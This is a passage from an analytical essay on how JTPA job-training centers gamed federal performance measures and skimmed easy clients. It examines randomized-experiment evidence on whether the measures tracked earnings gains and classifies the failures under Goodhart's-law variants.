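Changes in the measure also changed what centers did for clients. Administrators told Courty and Marschke that when the department began to count jobs held about three months after exit, caseworkers started to follow former clients until then. Some centers offered child care, transport or clothing allowances, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on. The contact stopped after the third month. This help probably benefited some clients, so it wasn't pure gaming, but the timing makes it fairly plain that centers were trying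 to raise their measured results.

The timing of file closures and services is more direct evidence of gaming than the clients' characteristics are. Few high-school dropouts may enroll because few apply. It is much harder to explain through clients' wishes or needs why files were closed on the ninetieth day after the last service, or why help with child care ended just after the official follow-up. The center controlled these dates, and its choices followed the scoring rules.

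Courty and Marschke (2004) found signs that the manipulation went beyond paperwork and reduced what training achieved. They compared trainees' gains at centers that manipulated dates more and less, and the gains of trainees who left in June and in other months. They also checked whether centers cut training short at the end of the year. Barnow and Smith call the apparent loss "surprisingly large". The comparisons did not use random assignment, so centers that manipulated dates may also have been worse at training for other reasons.

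There is good evidence that centers acted to raise the measure, but much weaker evidence that they did so by choosing easy clients. The two findings may be connected, because a center that can wait to see who finds a job before deciding whom to count has less need to predict this at enrollment. Its score will be as high as if it had skimmed, while hard-to-place clients still get some help. If the findings are connected in this way, the 1992 rule change may have made skimming more attractive by removing an easier way to raise the score.

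### After JTPA

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA in 2000, increased the reward for skimming. Under JTPA, most states had used a formula that lowered a center's target if its clients were harder to serve. The new system replaced the formula with targets that the Department of Labor negotiated with each state, although some states told Barnow and Smith that the negotiations were largely one-sided. Under the law, targets were still supposed to take account of client characteristics, and a group of practitioners advising the department had recommended keeping a formula. Officials dropped it partly because they wanted the new program to look different and partly because states complained about collecting the data.

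Early reports suggested that local agencies became choosier. In 2002 an internal Department of Labor study cited a survey by the department's Chicago office, which found that agencies were registering only half as many people as under JTPA. The study attributed this partly to start-up problems, but also to agencies' fear of missing their targets. The same year, Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, concluded that performance targets might be the "driving factor" in local agencies' choice of whom to serve (quoted in Heckman and colleagues). Neither finding measures how much selection changed, but both come from officials with little reason to exaggerate a problem in a federal program.

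Agencies may also have begun avoiding different people. One of the new measures was the rise in a client's earnings from the six months before entry to the six months after exit. A laid-off machinist with a good recent wage, an ideal client under JTPA, could now lower an agency's score even if he soon found work, while someone who had earned nothing in the six months before entry could only raise it. Agencies could still choose clients to improve their scores, but not necessarily those with the best prospects.

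Heckman and colleagues note that Australia and the Netherlands have used contracts in which the whole payment depends on performance. They list Koning and Heinrich (2010) among the studies of such systems' problems and unintended effects. JTPA's awards were a small part of most centers' budgets, so its record may be a poor guide to how providers behave when their entire income is at risk.

Barnow and Smith list four ways to reform the Workforce Investment Act's system, in order of preference, and a return to a formula like JTPA's comes last. Their first choice is to give a randomly chosen minority of clients only basic services, so that officials could score programs on estimated gains. Their second is to measure who gets served and how satisfied clients and employers are, and their third is to play down or scrap the current targets until further research justifies some. If a formula did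 return, they would not re-estimate it every year from a single year's data, a practice that had made JTPA's targets unstable. They also suggest it might make more sense to adjust for the characteristics of everyone eligible in an area than for those of the people enrolled, because a center chooses its clients but not its population. That would be fair to centers in poor districts, but it would also restore the full reward for skimming, since a center's target would stay the same whichever residents it enrolled.

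## What the randomized experiment shows about the target and the cost of skimming

Enrollment records show who got into JTPA but not who benefited. The National JTPA Study admitted applicants by lottery, which makes it possible to estimate the benefits. Its data help answer whether the clients who looked best on the official measures also gained the most, and how much the program lost if centers chose clients for their measured outcomes.

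### The experiment

The study ran at 16 centers. Its designers tried to pick centers at random, but so many refused that the designers used volunteers instead. They also left out small centers to save money. The 16 looked much like the rest on average.

Staff at each center accepted applicants, and a lottery then assigned them to a treatment group, which could use JTPA services, or a control group, which could not for 18 months. Surveys recorded employment and earnings about 18 months after the lottery and, for a random subsample, again at about 30 months. In the treatment group, 41 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women never enrolled. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, therefore divided each group's average gain by the share who enrolled, which assumes that the others gained nothing from the program. Since about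 half of the non-enrollees whom Kemple and colleagues interviewed had received some services, the adjustment may overstate the gains a little.

Heckman and Smith report in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* that the program lowered young men's average earnings over the 18 months, and that Congress responded by cutting the youth budget, which had been $540 million in 1994. Counting how many of these young men had jobs could not have revealed the loss in earnings.

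Even an experiment can't reveal any one person's gain, because nobody is in both groups. Suppose two trainees earn 4 and 10 thousand dollars and two controls earn 2 and 8. The average gain is 2. Training may have added 2 for everybody, or it may have raised one person from 2 to 10 and lowered another from 8 to 4. The data would be identical. What the lottery does provide is the average gain for any group $g$ that researchers define by characteristics recorded beforehand, such as women with 12 years of schooling:

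$$\Delta_g = E(Y_1 \mid g) - E(Y_0 \mid g)$$

### Did the measures follow the gains?

Heckman and colleagues divided the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping groups by race, age, schooling, marital status, time since their last job, welfare, food stamps and training center. They estimated each group's gain and its average on the official measures, which they reconstructed from the surveys because they lacked the centers' own follow-up data. Then they fitted a line through the 43 points:

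$$\Delta_g = \alpha + \beta M_g + \varepsilon_g$$

If $\beta$ is positive, groups that do well on the measure $M$ also tend to gain more, so a center that selects people to raise its score at least tends to favor those who gain more. The table gives the estimates for earnings gains in dollars, rescaled to convenient differences in $M$, with standard errors in brackets.

| Difference between groups | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
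|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more in hourly wage at exit | −578 (304) | −1,730 (1,281) | +465 (395) | −1,406 (1,653) |
| 10 points more in work at exit | −12 (94) | −207 (393) | +254 (138) | +367 (587) |
| $10 more in weekly earnings at 13 weeks | −37 (88) | −121 (365) | +67 (74) | −208 (318) |
| 10 points more in work at 13 weeks | +151 (148) | −187 (624) | +258 (249) | +1,872 (984) |

For women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at exit was associated with a $578 smaller gain in earnings over 18 months, while for men it was associated with a $465 larger gain. The wage at exit accounted for 8% of the variation in estimated gains for women and 3% for men (R-squared of 0.08 and 0.03). The main exception is men's employment at 13 weeks. Groups with employment rates ten percentage points higher gained about $1,900 more over 30 months, though even this estimate is slightly less than twice its standard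 error.

Heckman and colleagues ran the same regressions for gains in employment, which makes 32 estimates in all. Fifteen of the 16 estimates for women are negative, and 11 of the 16 for men are positive. Only one of the 32 is significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce if the measures and the gains were unrelated. They describe the correlation as essentially zero, which fits these estimates better than their further suggestion that the standards may have pushed centers away from efficiency.

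The low R-squared values are weaker evidence than they look. The gains are estimated with large errors, so a measure that tracked the true gains quite well could still have a low R-squared. There is also a bias in the measures' favor, because a group with lucky trainees will have both a high score and a high estimated gain.

Heckman and colleagues also conclude that measuring outcomes at 13 weeks instead of at exit was no improvement. They say that R-squared "nearly always" fell, but in their table it falls in 10 of 16 comparisons. For the employment measures alone, it falls in four and rises in four. The later date seems to have made little difference.

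Performance standards that poorly predict which clients will gain most could still motivate staff to work harder. If that extra effort raised every client's gain by $100, the regression line would move up without changing its slope, so the regression would not show the benefit. Heckman and colleagues know of only one test of this effect in a comparable program, a British study by Simon Burgess and colleagues (2004), which found that incentives raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

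### Earlier programs

Earlier evidence from other programs supports the JTPA result. In *Validating Performance Indicators for Employment and Training Programs*, Gay and Borus (1980) compared eight indicators with estimated 1973 earnings gains for trainees who had entered four federal programs between December 1968 and June 1970. The indicators then in official use, mostly based on job placements, were not useful for judging which programs worked better.

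Gay and Borus found that changes in weeks worked and wages from before the program to after it tracked the gains much better. This seems to favor the before-and-after comparison that later misled officials under the Workforce Investment Act, but Gay and Borus estimated the gains from a matched comparison group, without a lottery. If the matching missed the usual drop in earnings before entry, the later recovery in earnings would have inflated both the indicator and the estimated gain.

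Heckman and colleagues also tabulate Cragg's study, which also counts against the measures, and four others. Burt Barnow (1999), using the JTPA experiment, found at best a weak link between measured outcomes and gains. John Burghardt and Peter Schochet (2001) studied the Job Corps, a federal training program for disadvantaged young people, comparing centers ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with those ranked in the bottom third. An experiment showed no systematic difference in how much the two groups of centers improved participants' outcomes. This result is probably the most relevant for a manager, because performance standards are supposed to identify good centers, whereas the JTPA regressions compare groups of clients.

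Two studies were more favorable. Daniel Friedlander (1988) found that employment soon after entry was associated with larger earnings gains in most of the welfare-to-work programs he examined, though not with larger savings on welfare. Jeffrey Zornitsky and colleagues (1988) found that every measure they tried rose with the earnings gain in a program that trained mothers on welfare as home health aides. Heckman and colleagues point out that this program gave similar people the same training for one occupation. It probably led few of them into further schooling, so their early earnings were a better guide to their earnings gains.

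### What skimming cost

If measured outcomes and gains are nearly unrelated, choosing clients by their expected outcomes should cost little compared with choosing them at random. Heckman and colleagues checked this more directly by lining up the treatment group and the control group from the lowest earner to the highest and subtracting at each percentile $j$:

$$\Delta^{j} = Y_1^{j} - Y_0^{j}$$

The result shows how much particular people gained only if we assume that training leaves everyone's earnings rank unchanged, so that the median earner among trainees would also have been the median earner without training.

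For women, the gain over 18 months was zero up to the 20th percentile, about $800 from there to the 90th, and higher above that. For men, it was roughly flat from the 10th percentile to the 50th, then dipped and rose again, but these estimates are imprecise. On these figures, a center would not reduce the total gain by passing over women in the middle for women somewhat higher up, and would add about $800 per place by passing over women at the very bottom.

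The estimate of zero gain at the bottom depends heavily on the assumption about ranks. A fifth of the women in each group earned nothing, and if the assumption holds, they are the same sort of people and training didn't help them. But training may have put half of the women who would have earned nothing into work, while an equal number of others earned nothing because they had gone back to school. The percentiles would look the same, but some of the largest gains would be at the bottom.

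The percentiles also rank people by their actual earnings, which no caseworker knows in advance. A woman with poor prospects may end up in the middle of the ranking, so serving applicants who look hard to place is different from serving the bottom fifth and would probably cost less.

Comparing group averages doesn't require the assumption about ranks. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained $3,624, while other women lost $947. Since women on welfare tend to earn less afterwards, a center that avoided them to raise its score would have wasted money. But at 18 months the two groups' earnings gains were nearly equal. The federal formula also lowered a center's target for enrolling welfare recipients, so centers had less reason to avoid this group.

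Among men, skimming looks efficient. Those who had a job when they entered the experiment gained $2,839 over 18 months, while those outside the labor force lost $2,194. This was the only one of 16 comparisons among men that was significant at the 5 percent level, compared with four of 16 among women. Two of those four were by time since last job, and the gains followed no clear pattern. Women who had last worked three to five months earlier lost $7,677 over 30 months, while those who had last worked nine to eleven months earlier gained $5,245.

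### Is fairness the only objection left?

From this evidence, Heckman and colleagues concluded in 2002 that skimming produced only modest gains or losses in efficiency and that opposition to it "must come on equity grounds". The same evidence implies that favoring the hardest to serve would also sacrifice little efficiency. In a 2011 chapter, *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith call the problem of cream skimming overstated.

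The fairness objection to skimming also has limits. Everyone eligible for JTPA was disadvantaged, so skimming did not divert money to the middle class. Heckman and colleagues note that some of the dozens of other programs at the time may have better suited the people who were hardest to serve.

The claim about efficiency is stronger than the data support. Women with less than ten years of schooling gained $1,029 over 18 months, and women with more than 12 years gained $971. The standard errors are $643 and $817, so the true difference could plausibly be about $2,000 in either direction, more than twice the typical gain. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge in the 2002 paper that skimming could cause substantial losses that their samples don't reveal. It is fair to say that they found no clear cost, but the estimates don't show that the cost is small.

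The number of people behind the estimates is also unclear. Both the 2002 paper and the 2011 chapter give the same sample sizes for women and men, 4,886 at 18 months and 1,147 at 30 months, although the text describes the women's sample as larger. The figures may be totals for both sexes, or someone may have copied them from one table to the other. The standard errors are a better guide to precision, and they are very large at 30 months.

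These gains do not account for the cost of serving each client. If clients with little schooling need longer courses, the same gain would cost more to produce, and skimming would look better than it does here. If they mostly got cheap help with a job search, skimming would look worse.

A more serious problem is that the lottery included only people the centers had already accepted. In Corpus Christi, about two thirds of applicants were never accepted. Heckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical program that has room for half of its applicants, who come in four equally common types.

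| Type of applicant | Gain | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gets along with the instructor, takes the first job | 100 | 50 |
| Gets along with the instructor, searches longer | 120 | 20 |
| Doesn't get along, takes the first job | 50 | 50 |
| Doesn't get along, searches longer | 80 | 10 |

A center that selects for gains serves the people who get along with the instructor, and their average gain is 110. A center that selects for its score serves the people who take the first job, and the average gain falls to 75. But a researcher who sees only the people served will find no link between the score and the gain, because skimming has left only people with a measured outcome of 50. A correlation near zero among accepted applicants is therefore compatible with a real loss among all applicants, though nothing suggests that JTPA's selection was anywhere near this strict, and the Corpus Christi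 caseworkers tended to select in the opposite direction.

Centers may also have changed the services they offered to raise their scores, for example by replacing courses with quick help finding a job. The experiment took place while the standards were in force, so comparing groups within it can't show how much participants lost from any such change.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a proxy can go wrong:

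- In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal.
- In extremal Goodhart, pushing the proxy to unusual values leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal.
- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different aims from the regulator's causes the failure.

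The regressional variant fits the JTPA measures closely. Since $Y_1 = \Delta + Y_0$, the untreated outcome is what separates the proxy from the goal. Ignoring the difference between short-run and long-run gains, the slope of a line that predicts the gain from the outcome is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta, Y_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta, Y_0)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)}$$

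Suppose gains are uncorrelated with untreated outcomes, and untreated outcomes have five times the standard deviation of gains. The slope is then 1/26, so choosing a client who will earn $1,000 more adds only about $38 of gain on average. The slope is negative only if people with higher untreated outcomes gain so much less than others that the negative covariance between gains and untreated outcomes is larger in magnitude than the variance of gains.

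The adversarial variant also applies, because the centers chose the participants and the Department of Labor set the target. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for cases in which the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the proxy, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Closing files on convenient dates resembles that story, since the centers' own actions changed the measure. Skimming is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects and so makes the regressional problem worse.

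But their definition of a Goodhart effect requires a relationship between the measure and the goal that weakens under pressure, and that relationship may never have been strong. The people Gay and Borus studied entered training more than a decade before JTPA's awards existed, and placement was already a useless guide. Those programs may also have been under some pressure to place people, so the study may not show how placement performed as a measure without pressure. Still, it makes a poor choice of measure at least as likely an explanation as a good measure that the awards made unreliable.

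In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) tested directly for a collapse in the correlation between a performance measure and the organization's true goal. They estimated the correlation before and after the measure came into use, reasoning that gaming should lower it. Their JTPA data were consistent with a fall, although the support is fairly weak. This result and Gay and Borus's can both be right, because a correlation that was low from the start could have fallen further.

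Whether pursuing a bad proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines an existing model of AI systems with simplified objectives. In one example, the true value is the sum of two goods, and the proxy counts only the first. Maximizing the proxy uses all the resources on the first good and yields a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each good, a total of 6, and a small improvement for someone who began with 2 of each, a total of 4. The Corpus Christi caseworkers had only a weak preference for the applicants who would gain most, so pressure to raise the score could do less harm there than at a center that chose well.

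In 2002 Heckman and colleagues recommended long-term studies to find short-run measures that track gains. They later observed that a measure can come to track the goal less well once staff start looking for every way to raise it. One study might therefore not be enough, and officials would have to repeat the check once the measure was in use. Federal law still relies on outcome levels. As of April 2025, the first indicator for adult programs in the U.S. Code was the percentage of participants in unsubsidized jobs during the second quarter after they leave.
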